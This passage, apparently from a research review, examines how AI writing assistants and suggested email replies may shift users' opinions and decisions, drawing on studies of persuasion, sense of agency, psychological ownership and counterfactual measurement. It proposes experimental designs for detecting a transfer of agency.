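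Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

A rough upper limit for the hidden effect is about 0.12 standard deviations, a third of the effect of the open conversation. This is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, assuming three equal groups and no adjustment for earlier opinions. Adjustment would probably narrow the interval. The limit applies to hidden arguments only as often as they occurred in ordinary use. Someone who rarely mentions economic policy to a chatbot will see few arguments about it, so each argument may have had more effect than the total suggests.

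Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into persuasive conversations. A similar caution applies to the writing experiments. Participants had to write about disputed issues such as fracking, which few people write about at work, and the assistant pushed one side throughout.

The effect of an open conversation can last. In one of the experiments that Walter (2025) reports in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, talking to an AI reduced polarization by 20 percentage points, and the effect lasted a month. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations that reduced people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days. Priming is unlikely to explain effects that last this long. These results make it more plausible that opinions formed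 with a writing assistant could also last, but they don't show it, because the situations differ.

### Arguing with a chatbot and signing a text

When a chatbot argues to a project manager that the new office layout will reduce noise, the claim remains the chatbot's. The manager can doubt it, ask for evidence or forget it.

An inline suggestion with the same claim proposes what she should say. If she accepts it and sends the message, she has told her colleagues that the claim is her opinion. They may agree with her, quote her or ask her to explain it at a meeting, and each time she has a reason to defend it. She may never see the sentence as an attempt to persuade her, so she has less reason to push back as the warned chatbot users did.

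People will accept AI-written text as a statement of their views with few changes. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 1,501 British adults gave their views on political proposals. An AI then wrote a paragraph from each person's rating, notes or own text, and the researchers asked the person to edit it until it reflected their opinion. People changed the paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were minor. The AI may have captured many of their views well, because it worked from what they had told it. But some people may have left a paragraph unchanged only because they didn't object to it.

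The eight-week experiment therefore puts a limit on how much people absorb from hidden arguments they read in passing, but not on how much their beliefs change when they send an assistant's words as their own. Opinions shifted by about 0.2 standard deviations after a single writing session in 2023, several times more than after eight weeks of hidden arguments. But the topics differed, and the writers gave their opinions within minutes of writing. A fair comparison would require giving people a slightly biased writing assistant for eight weeks of ordinary work and asking for their opinions some time after they stopped using it.

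## Do writers feel that suggested words are their own?

Self-persuasion can explain lasting changes of opinion only if people regard the suggestions they accept as their own words. The evidence on this is mixed. In experiments, people feel less ownership of text they wrote with AI than of text they wrote alone. Yet they sign it, many say they were in control, and a week later some can't tell which parts involved AI. None of this reliably shows who made a decision, because people infer from clues whether they caused something, and those clues can mislead them.

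### How people conclude that they did something

The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that people don't directly observe their thoughts causing their actions but infer it, much as they infer that one billiard ball has moved another. In *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), Wegner and Wheatley proposed that this inference depends on three conditions. The thought has to come shortly before the act (priority), fit the act (consistency), and be its only apparent cause (exclusivity).

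In their example, you look at a tree on a windless day, think a certain branch is about to move, and see it move. If this kept happening, you would start to feel that you were moving the branch. You wouldn't feel this if the branch moved before you thought of it, if something else moved instead, or if you noticed a lumberjack at work on the tree.

Wegner and Wheatley tested the idea on 51 students. Each sat opposite an accomplice posing as another participant, and the two rested their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse. They moved a cursor slowly over a picture of about 50 small objects, stopping about every 30 seconds. After each stop, the student rated how much they had intended it, from 0 to 100. The student also heard words through headphones, supposedly as a mild distraction. On four trials, the accomplice had secret instructions to stop the cursor on a particular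 object, such as a swan. The student heard the object's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds or 1 second before the stop, or 1 second after it.

Students rated these forced stops as more intended when they heard the word 1 or 5 seconds beforehand than when they heard it much earlier or after the stop. Ratings averaged 52 for forced stops and 56 for stops that the accomplice left to the student.

This evidence is thin. The accomplice couldn't always stop on the right object, so only 27 to 40 students gave a usable rating at each time point, and only eight gave one at all four. The predicted pattern was statistically significant, but not by much (p ≈ 0.03). Many students had also been looking for the object they had just heard named, so they may have wanted the cursor to stop there. And because they were moving the board together with the accomplice, they may reasonably have felt that they moved it,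 even at moments when the accomplice was steering.

The argument about suggested replies depends only on the claim that the feeling of having caused something is an inference and can be wrong. Wegner went much further and concluded that the real causes of behaviour are always unconscious.

### Priming an outcome

In *On the inference of personal authorship*, Aarts, Custers and Wegner (2005) replaced the human partner with a computer. Two grey squares, one the participant's and one the computer's, ran in opposite directions around a ring of eight tiles. At a signal, the participant pressed a key to stop the squares, and one tile turned black. The experimenters told participants that this tile marked where one of the two squares had stopped, and asked how much they had caused the stop, from 1 ("not at all me") to 10 ("absolutely me"). The program had already fixed the tile, so the timing of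 the keypress made no difference.

On some trials, the same tile flashed for 34 milliseconds just before the signal, too briefly for anyone to report seeing it. In three experiments with 53, 50 and 44 students, the flash raised ratings by about 1 to 1.4 points. The flash didn't change when the students pressed the key, so they don't seem to have been aiming for the tile.

Even with the flash, average ratings stayed close to the middle of the scale. In the third experiment they rose from 3.95 to 5.27, just below the midpoint of 5.5. On average, the flash moved people from thinking that the computer had probably stopped the square to being undecided about whether they had stopped it themselves.

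Later studies with hidden primes have had trouble finding such effects. *Modulation of Reaction Times and Sense of Agency via Subliminal Priming* tested 38 people, some with a movement disorder and some without. Whether a hidden prime matched or contradicted a response made no significant difference to how much control either group felt. Linser and Goschke reported in 2007 that hidden primes gave people an illusion of control. Researchers who repeated that work set the visibility of the primes for each person beforehand, instead of sorting people afterwards by how much they had noticed. In their first experiment, only visible primes affected how much control people felt, and in their second, neither visible nor hidden primes did.

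Visible primes matter more for email, since suggested replies are in plain view, but the results for those conflict too. Aarts and colleagues doubled the length of the flash for some students and found about the same increase, although fewer than half of those students noticed anything. *You should read this!* (2013) found the opposite with words. Participants were shown "left" or "right" and then chose freely which of two buttons to press, which produced a tone. When the word was hidden, they felt more responsible for the tone after pressing the matching button than after pressing the other one, but when they could read the word, they felt less responsible after pressing the matching button.

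### Giving someone else the credit

People can also fail to recognise their own actions. In a discredited technique called facilitated communication, a helper supports the hand of a person who can't speak while that person appears to type. Many helpers believed that their clients were writing sentences and even long reports. But when researchers played different questions to the helper and the client through headphones, the typed answers matched the questions the helper heard.

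In *Clever Hands* (2003), Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow asked 19 students to answer questions on behalf of a partner whose fingers rested on theirs. The students were supposed to sense the partner's unconscious muscle movements and press a "yes" or "no" key accordingly. The partner was an accomplice who heard none of the questions. The students correctly answered 87% of the easy questions, such as whether a year has 15 months, and credited the partner with 36% of the influence on the answers.

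In another experiment, some of the 66 students watched a film that presented facilitated communication as effective, and others watched one that debunked it. The first group credited the partner with 41% of the influence and the second with 24%, but the number of questions they got right didn't differ significantly. Believing that the partner could be answering therefore increased the credit students gave the partner, but apparently didn't change their answers.

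The figures may exaggerate the confusion. The experimenters told even the sceptical group that the method might work with students, and on a scale that can't go below zero, any uncertainty produces an average above zero. Most students also correctly gave themselves more credit than the partner.

### What this predicts for a suggested reply

When the project manager taps "Sure, I'll be there", she meets Wegner's first two conditions almost perfectly. She reads the sentence a second or two before she sends it, and what she sends matches it word for word. Neither condition requires her to have wanted to accept before she read the button. She could therefore feel strongly that she had decided to come, even if a different menu would have led her to decline.

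The third condition should work against this, because a labelled button is an obvious alternative cause. *You should read this!* supports that prediction, because people felt less responsible when they did what a visible word named. However, the experiment compared them with people who went against the word, and doing so may have made those people feel especially independent. A project manager who ignores all three buttons and types her own reply might also feel independent, even if she reuses some of their wording.

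Unlike the students with the racing squares, who had no influence on the tile, the project manager really does tap the button and send the message. But it is uncertain whether her answer came from her own reasons or from the suggestions on offer. Participants in these experiments never had to judge that, so the prediction extends Wegner's theory beyond what he tested.

### Do people feel that AI-written text is theirs?

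Studies of writing with AI mostly measure psychological ownership, the feeling that something is "mine" regardless of who legally owns it. A common questionnaire averages people's answers about personal ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection. Psychological ownership differs from a sense of agency. The project manager may be certain that she chose to send "Thanks!" but feel no emotional connection to it.

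In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help*, Joshi and Vogel (2024) asked people to produce stories of 150 to 200 words about three given nouns. Each of the 31 people whose data they kept wrote one story alone and had a language model write three others from prompts of different lengths.

| | 3-word prompt | 50–100-word prompt | 150–200-word prompt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
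| Psychological ownership (1–7) | 1.80 | 3.90 | 4.57 | 6.29 |
| Similarity of the story to what the person typed (0–1) | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 1.61 | 2.68 | 3.90 | 4.10 |

The low score for three-word prompts seems accurate, since most people typed only the three nouns and the model wrote the rest. Writing a prompt as long as the story was about as demanding as writing the story itself, yet people felt 1.7 points less ownership of the result (last two columns). This could be because the model had changed their wording or because they knew that a model was involved. Researchers could separate these explanations by returning some people's own text unchanged and telling them that an AI had rewritten it. If ownership still fell, believing that an AI was involved would be enough to reduce it, as Wegner's third condition predicts.

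People don't necessarily credit an AI publicly for text they feel they don't own. In research published in 2024, Fiona Draxler and colleagues asked people to write postcards themselves, or to edit or choose cards that an AI had written, and then to sign them. As Joshi and Vogel summarise the results, people felt no ownership of the AI's text but did not list the AI as an author. Draxler and her colleagues called this the AI ghostwriter effect. Convention may partly explain it, because people also sign birthday cards with printed verses and nobody thinks they are claiming to have written them. Choosing a finished card is similar to choosing a suggested reply, and the result suggests that a signature is weak evidence that the sender feels the words are their own.

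### Suggestions in the writer's own style

In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) studied inline suggestions in a setting closer to office work. They had 176 people write a business email without AI, a project proposal with AI suggestions, and a cover letter with suggestions from "Emma", an AI presented as a writing coach. Pressing a button brought up one sentence in grey, which the writer could accept or ignore. For half the participants, the system imitated the style of a writing sample they had supplied.

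On a seven-point scale, ownership was 1.03 points lower for the proposal than for the unaided email, and 0.85 lower for the cover letter. The AI may not explain all of this difference, because everyone wrote the email alone and the other two texts with AI. People might feel less attached to a proposal for a product feature than to an email even if they write both alone. The cover letter result is more convincing, since a text about one's own strengths ought to feel personal.

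The comparison of styles is more reliable because the researchers assigned people to styles at random. Matching the writer's style raised the feeling of ownership by 0.43 points, a bit less than half of what the assisted texts had lost. Ownership rose even though matching also increased the AI's share of the text by about five percentage points.

This is the closest these studies come to the pattern Wegner's theory predicts. A sentence in the project manager's usual style is more consistent with what she might have thought, and it looks less like the work of something else. But Zhang and colleagues did not measure whether style matching changed what people decided to say. Supplying a writing sample, which the other group did not have to do, may also have made people feel more invested in the result. Draxler's group found that personalising the AI's text did not change their ghostwriter effect,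 so the benefit of style matching may not apply when people receive a complete text.

Short suggestions seem to reduce writers' sense of ownership less than longer ones do. In *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing* (Pereira, Komarlu and Mobeirek, 2023), 16 students wrote a complaint about old computers and a request for funding. Half of them had Google's inline suggestions of a few words, and the other half could request longer passages from GPT-3. For the complaint, the more familiar task, the median ownership rating was 5 out of 5 with the short suggestions and 3.5 with the longer passages. Some people found the short suggestions unnecessary because they resembled what they had been about to write. With eight people in each group and two quite different tools, the size of the difference means little. Still, if a suggestion only finishes a sentence the writer already had in mind, she has good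 reason to feel that the sentence is hers.

Feeling in control of a text differs from feeling that it is one's own. The writers whom Bhat and colleagues interviewed reported a strong sense of control, even though some had made points they had not planned to make. This is consistent with low ownership scores, because someone who can accept or reject every sentence controls each step but may not feel much attachment to the finished text. The act of accepting a suggestion probably adds to the sense of ownership. Joshi and Vogel cite an experiment by Lehmann and colleagues in which people felt more ownership of suggestions they had to accept by hand than of those the software inserted automatically.

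### Working for it

Effort is another clue people use, and it can mislead them too. In *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (Joshi and Vogel, 2026), people again had an AI write short stories, but submitting a short prompt took some work. In one version, they had to hold down the button for up to a minute. In another, they had to move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. Longer prompts required less waiting or sliding.

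Among 29 people, the median prompt was 15 words with an ordinary button, 35 with the delay and 49 with the slider. Median ownership, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 28, 41 and 47.5 respectively. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so some of the increase could come from practice or from comparing the later stories with the first one.

Longer prompts don't seem to fully explain the increase. The number of words was only weakly related to ownership, while mental demand was the best predictor. One participant said that the slider gave them "a slightly deeper connection since I sort of had to work for it", even though moving a slider contributes nothing to a story.

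In a second experiment, 30 other people also saw AI-generated questions about how they might expand their prompts. With the delay or the slider, the typical prompt grew to about 150 words, but ownership was not significantly higher than in the first experiment. A moderate gain could easily fail to reach significance in groups of this size. With the delay, median ownership was 59, compared with 41 in the first experiment, which might be a real difference.

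Preston and Wegner found in *The Eureka Error* that unrelated effort can lead people to take credit for someone else's solution. Pairs took turns solving anagrams while doing a separate task, such as squeezing a handgrip. People more often claimed a partner's answer as their own if they had exerted themselves while working on the anagram and the effort eased as the answer appeared.

An inline suggestion can create a similar sequence. The writer gets stuck and searches for a way to continue, then a sentence appears. She might mistake her relief for the feeling of having found the words herself. A suggested reply appears before she has made any effort, so it should be harder to mistake for her own idea. Researchers could test this by showing people the same sentence either before they start writing or once they have paused, and later asking whose idea it was.

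### Remembering who wrote what

A writer may remember a suggestion differently from how she felt when she accepted it. In 1989 Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had people in groups of four take turns naming members of a category, such as musical instruments. Afterwards, each person tried to recall their own answers and to think of new ones. They were told to avoid other people's answers but included some in both tasks, most often those of the person who had spoken just before them. Psychologists call this unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia.

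A suggestion also comes just before the writer's turn, and unlike an answer from another person, it has no face or voice to help her remember where it came from. Once she accepts it, the text usually turns the same colour as the rest of the draft.

In a preregistered experiment from 2025, Tim Zindulka and colleagues had 184 people come up with ideas and write them out in more detail, sometimes alone and sometimes with a chatbot. A week later, the researchers asked them which ideas and texts had involved AI. People were less accurate when they had used AI than when they had not, and least accurate when they had used it for only one of the two steps.

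Writing with inline suggestions mixes the two sources in much the same way, often within a sentence. If a colleague asks the project manager next week whether the claim about the new office layout reducing noise was originally hers or the software's, she may honestly credit herself with the software's suggestion or attribute her own idea to the software. Researchers who want to know how people felt about a suggestion should therefore ask them soon after they used it, and should keep a record of what the software offered.

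### Credit and blame

Recipients have to judge authorship with even less information. In Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung's 2020 experiment, participants assigned some of the blame to the AI instead of their partners when conversations went badly. They also trusted their partners more when the messaging app offered suggested replies.

Hohenstein and Jung compared the AI to a "moral crumple zone". Madeleine Clare Elish coined the phrase for people who take the blame when an automated system fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In the messaging experiment, the software instead took blame that would otherwise have gone to a person.

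However, in the larger experiments that Hohenstein and colleagues published in 2023, people judged a partner more negatively if they suspected that the partner was using suggested replies. Together, these results give a sender some reason to keep quiet about a suggestion while things are going well and to mention it when they go wrong. For example, a project manager who accepted a meeting and then missed it might say that she had only tapped a suggested reply.

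Such an excuse could be true, false or a sincere mistake. No study seems to have tracked how often people disown AI-drafted messages sent from their own inboxes. A study of this would have to include messages that people typed themselves, because people also regret those and say they didn't mean them.

### Is feeling in charge evidence of having decided?

The feeling of having made a decision is useful evidence only if it is more common among people who made the decision than among people who didn't. In Wegner and Wheatley's experiment, students rated forced stops as almost as intentional as their own. The researchers designed the task to be confusing, so the feeling is probably a better guide in ordinary life. But a suggested reply could confuse writers in a similar way, because they read a fitting sentence just before sending it, whether or not they had already decided what to say.

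Suppose, to simplify, that the project manager decides 80% of her replies herself and that the menu decides the other 20%. Suppose also that she feels in charge of 95% of the first kind and 85% of the second. If she tells us that she felt in charge of a particular reply, the chance that she decided it is:

(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.85) ≈ 82%

We would have put the chance at 80% without asking her. If she says she did not feel in charge, it falls to about 57%, so with these numbers her doubts would be more informative than her confidence. Even her doubts would not be conclusive, because the students in *Clever Hands* credited a partner with answers they had produced entirely themselves.

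Psychological ownership is a worse guide to who decided, because it depends so much on wording and effort. The project manager may feel no ownership of a stock refusal that she chose for good reasons. She may also feel that a warm draft sounds just like her, even though it commits her to something she would have refused.

A writer's sense of ownership may be a better guide to what she does next. Joshi and Vogel cite research linking psychological ownership to a greater sense of responsibility. If that holds for email, a writer who doesn't feel that a draft is hers may check it less carefully for promises she can't keep.

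## How could a transfer of agency be measured?

People's feelings are a poor guide to who decided on a reply, so researchers have to compare the reply with the one the same person would have sent without suggestions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses D(1) for the decision a person makes with an AI's recommendation and D(0) for the decision they would make in the same case without it. Suggestions have changed the project manager's answer if D(1) and D(0) differ.

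Nobody can observe both, because she answers each email only once. Researchers therefore have to compare groups of people, which reveals less about individuals than one might expect.

### What the usual measures miss

The acceptance rate includes everyone who would have given the same answer anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues measured how large that share can be in a Wisconsin court, where a judge decided whether to demand cash bail from arrested people. A risk-assessment tool produced a recommendation for every case, but the judge saw it only in a random selection of cases. The decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases where the judge saw it and 69.9% of the cases where the judge didn't. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, a much smaller effect than the 75.5% match rate alone might suggest.

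Sentiment and felt control are also poor measures of a transfer of agency. A reply can become warmer without changing what the sender promises, and people can feel in charge of a reply even when the suggested options determined its content.

Researchers could also ask people what they would have written. When Welzel and Vincent asked their 47 participants whether they would have done the task differently without the AI suggestion, 28 gave answers that implied they would. Fifteen mentioned different content and 11 different wording. But the participants had already read the suggestion, so they were guessing what they would have done without it.

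### A hundred invitations

Suppose a company invites 200 employees to a meeting and randomly divides them into two groups of 100. In the group without suggested replies, 60 people accept. In the group with suggested replies, 80 people click a suggestion, 68 of them to accept. The other 20 type a reply, and 9 of them accept, which brings the group's total to 77.

The acceptance rate is 80% and the net shift towards yes is 17 percentage points, but neither figure is the share of people whose answer changed. Some people may have switched from no to yes and others from yes to no, for instance because a button reminded them that they could decline. These switches would partly cancel out in the net shift.

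Let *u* be the share who switched from no to yes, and *d* the share who switched from yes to no. If we ignore chance differences between the groups, then:

u − d = 0.77 − 0.60 = 0.17

share changed = u + d = 0.17 + 2d

The value of *d* can be anywhere from 0 to 0.23. It can't be higher because only 23 people said no with suggestions, and everyone who switched to no must be among them. The share of people whose answer changed could therefore be anywhere from 17% to 63%.

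| Answer without and with suggestions | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes both times | 60 | 37 |
| No, then yes | 17 | 40 |
| Yes, then no | 0 | 23 |
| No both times | 23 | 0 |
| Changed | 17 | 63 |

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the general rule. If a share *p*₀ says yes without suggestions and a share *p*₁ says yes with them, then:

max(p₀ − p₁, 0) ≤ d ≤ min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

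If half of each group said yes, the net shift would be zero, but the suggestions could have changed nobody's answer or everybody's. A larger experiment would reduce the chance error, which in this example is about 13 points either way on the 17-point shift, but the range from 17% to 63% would remain even with a million people in each group. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) adds that random assignment doesn't narrow such a range either, though the ends of the range are possible only in extreme cases.

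Information about people narrows the range. Suppose half of each group had a free calendar and the other half had a clash. Without suggestions, 48 of the 50 free people and 12 of the 50 busy people said yes. With suggestions, 49 free people and 28 busy people did. At most one free person could have switched from yes to no, since only one said no with suggestions. At most 12 busy people could have switched that way, since only 12 would have said yes without suggestions. The upper limit for *d* therefore falls from 23% to 13%, and the share of people whose answer changed now lies between 17% and 43%.

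In all these figures, a reply is either yes or no. A project manager might tap "Sure, I'll be there" when they would otherwise have offered to come for the first half hour. If researchers record both answers as yes, the reply counts as unchanged. Researchers need a separate category for conditional answers, because a short menu is most likely to leave those out.

### Did the people who typed resist?

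Only 45% of the people who typed said yes, compared with 60% of the group without suggestions. This gap may reflect who chose to type, since people who want to decline or explain a problem have more reason to type than people who just want to say yes. It therefore doesn't show that the people who typed resisted the menu or reacted against it.

At least three explanations fit the numbers. Nine of the 20 might have said yes anyway, unaffected by the suggestions. Only five might have said yes without suggestions, in which case reading the agreeable buttons persuaded four more. Or 12 might have said yes without suggestions, three of whom reacted against seeing them. The total without suggestions is 60 acceptances, so the clickers would have supplied 51, 55 or 48 of them respectively, all of which are possible.

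The comparison would be fair if the experimenters, not the participants, decided who had to type.

### Rival explanations for the 17 points

Even a perfectly measured shift doesn't reveal its cause. At least seven things could produce it, and several could operate at once.

| Cause | What happens | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Menu effect | People pick from the answers on offer, and the one they wanted is missing | Adding a button for the missing answer brings replies back towards the unaided ones |
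| Saved effort | People send a reply they like less because it is quicker | The shift disappears if sending a suggestion takes as long as typing |
| Default effect | People keep whatever is already in place unless they have a reason to change it | The shift is larger when the text is already in the draft than when it is on a button |
| Anchoring | People stay too close to the first answer they have | The shift shrinks if people settle on an answer before they see any suggestions |
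| New information | The suggestion tells people something, such as that they may decline | The shift disappears if people already know it, but survives a complete change of wording |
| Priming | Reading the words makes related words or ideas come to mind more easily | Typed replies change even if people can't click the suggestions and learn nothing from them |
| Compliance with the experimenter | Participants do what they think the researchers want | The shift depends on what people believe the study is for |

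Acceptance rates can't show why people accept suggestions. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (2021), for example, people writing emails accepted suggestions 10% of the time when they saw one phrase, 15% when they saw three and 19% when they saw six. They also had much lower odds of editing an accepted phrase if they had chosen it from six than if it was the only one. A likely reason is that a longer list more often contains something that fits. If so, acceptance could go up while the messages moved closer to what people would have written without suggestions.

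Default effects and saved effort are also hard to tell apart, because a writer who accepted a suggestion for either reason would press the same key. One of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed said that suggestions were "more like a default", and another said that if they agreed with a suggestion, "I would leave it in", even though the program added a suggestion to the text only if the writer accepted it. A third writer said that thinking of a sentence took more effort than reading one and deciding whether to agree.

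Anchoring has better experimental support. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi et al., 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI's assessment from the start, and others saw it only after recording a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right, and rarely changed their answers when it disagreed. The difference was minimal for critical or life-threatening findings, which suggests anchoring may matter less when the stakes are high. Recording an answer first did not lengthen the task.

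### An experiment to separate them

A single experiment could test most of these explanations if the researchers randomly assigned people to four versions of the same inbox.

| What the writer sees | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | Gives the unaided replies |
| Suggestions as plain text that she can't click or paste | Compared with no suggestions: the effect of reading them |
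| Suggestions she can click | Compared with plain text: the effect of being able to send them with a tap |
| Suggestions she can click, shown after she has noted her intended answer | Compared with ordinary clickable ones: the effect of seeing suggestions first |

Suppose 60% of people say yes without suggestions, 63% when suggestions appear as plain text, and 77% when they appear as buttons. Reading the suggestions would then account for three points of the increase, and being able to tap them would account for the other 14. Priming, new information and anchoring could all contribute to the three points but could not easily explain the other 14, which would suggest saved effort or a menu effect. Adding a button for a conditional yes would help to separate those two explanations.

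Noting an intention may change people's answers even without suggestions, because it makes them think or makes them feel committed. Half of the people without suggestions should therefore note their intention too. Researchers could also use the notes to count how many people switched from yes to no and how many from no to yes, and compare both numbers with the switches people made without suggestions. This would directly estimate the two kinds of change that the totals can't separate, but only for people who had stated an intention.

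Afterwards, to test for behaviour priming, everyone should answer a message on another subject, such as a request to review a report, without any suggestions. If people who had seen mostly agreeable buttons agreed more often here too, the cause could be priming, or they could be complying with what they thought the researchers wanted. To separate the two, the experimenters could tell some participants that the study is about agreeable replies and others that it is about typing speed.

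Every group should be tested both with and without a time limit, a comparison missing from Wenker's experiment. Suppose that suggestions raise acceptances from 60% to 77% when people have enough time, and from 66% to 85% when they are in a hurry. The increase would be 19 percentage points under time pressure and 17 without it, so time pressure would hardly have increased the suggestions' influence. Late replies, most of them typed, should stay in the analysis.

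The main practical obstacle is sample size. If each person answered one email, the study would need about 115 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a shift from 60% to 77%. It would need nearly 1,500 per group to detect a shift from 60% to 65%, which is still more than one would expect from priming alone. Having each person answer several emails would reduce these numbers. Testing the default effect, which this design leaves out, would need another version of the inbox with the suggested reply already in the draft.

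### Isn't delegating a decision too?

A writer may hand over a choice deliberately. Someone with forty messages to answer might decide that any polite acknowledgement will do and tap the first suggestion. Her replies may differ from the ones she would have typed, but she has judged that the difference doesn't matter. If she would endorse what she sent after thinking it over, it's hard to say what she has lost.

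Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) accept part of this argument in *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude. They hold that deferring to an AI isn't disempowering in itself, but becomes a problem when it leads people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really theirs or act against their values. Some users had sent messages the AI had drafted and later regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values in about 0.018% of conversations, which they consider a lower limit because many people who regret a message never go back and tell the chatbot.

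Whether a writer endorses a reply is a separate question from whether it differs from the counterfactual one. The project manager may be glad that a button reminded her she could decline, even though it changed her reply. If she agrees to every meeting out of habit and regrets it, she may reject a reply that the suggestions didn't change, but the software isn't responsible for that regret. The clearest case of an unwanted transfer is a reply that differs from the counterfactual one and that the writer would not endorse.

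Research on appropriate reliance offers a way to combine the two tests. It asks whether people follow an AI's advice when the advice is right and ignore it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 such studies and found that 20 recorded people's own decision before showing them the advice. Researchers can then calculate how often people switch when they were wrong and the advice was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the advice was wrong. Trust ratings can't replace these rates, since someone may trust a system highly simply because it tends to agree with them.

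An invitation has no correct answer, but the answer the writer endorses later could take its place.

| | She later endorses her own first answer | She later endorses the suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| She kept her own answer | She was right to rely on herself | She missed a better reply |
| She switched to the suggestion | She lost some power of decision | She gained from the suggestion |

The method works only when her first answer differs from the suggestion. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that researchers can't infer reliance when the two already agree, and in routine email they often will agree. The method also assumes a single piece of advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces this assumption to earlier research in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor". A menu with both a yes and a no doesn't advise either answer,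 so the table suits a full draft from Gemini better than three short buttons.

### Can people tell what they endorse?

People endorse AI-written text readily, even when it differs from their own in ways they say they dislike. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, some participants wrote an account of their political views and later edited an AI's account of them. They preferred the AI version in 63% of cases, and in just over half of those, they said it reflected their opinion better. Other people, who didn't know AI was involved, rated the writers. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident.

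Most of the writers did not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme. But in a second study with 669 people, warnings about such effects didn't reliably change how often people edited or preferred the AI text. They may have accepted sounding slightly more extreme in return for clearer writing. So a writer who endorses a whole draft may not endorse every change in it.

Some endorsements may also be little more than a response to what is on the screen. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI-written answers and explain their choice. In four cases per person, the page that asked for the explanation secretly showed the answer they had rejected. People failed to report 91% of these swaps, and some praised details that appeared only in the rejected answer. But they had no personal stake in these texts. The project manager would be much more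 likely to notice if someone told her she had declined a meeting she had agreed to attend, though she might not notice a swap between two friendly acceptances.

Asking writers for their reasons doesn't solve the problem. When writers in *Think Before You Accept* (2026) had to justify their decisions about AI suggestions, some of those who accepted gave only vague approval. Seven answers just repeated the suggestion's stated benefit of better flow, readability or structure. Approval at the time is no more reliable, since Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a higher potential for disempowerment.

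Researchers could test endorsement better by waiting a few days, then showing the writer the reply she sent and the answer she had noted beforehand, written out at similar length and without labels, and asking which she stands by. By then she should know what each reply committed her to. But she may also know how the meeting went, and if it was dull, she may regret accepting for that reason alone.

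### Changing the reasons

Researchers can test whether a reply depends on the writer's own judgement by changing her reasons and checking whether her reply changes too. In a mock inbox, they could randomly give half the participants a free calendar and the other half one with a clash.

Suppose the results matched the earlier example. Without suggestions, 96% of free people and 24% of busy people said yes, a gap of 72 points. With suggestions, 98% and 56% said yes, a gap of 42 points. The replies would still depend on people's calendars, but much less. That would be stronger evidence of a transfer than the net shift of 17 points, because it would show that people with a good reason to decline had become less likely to act on it. If suggestions made everyone's replies warmer but left the gap at 72 points, the wording would have changed, but people would still be making the decision themselves.
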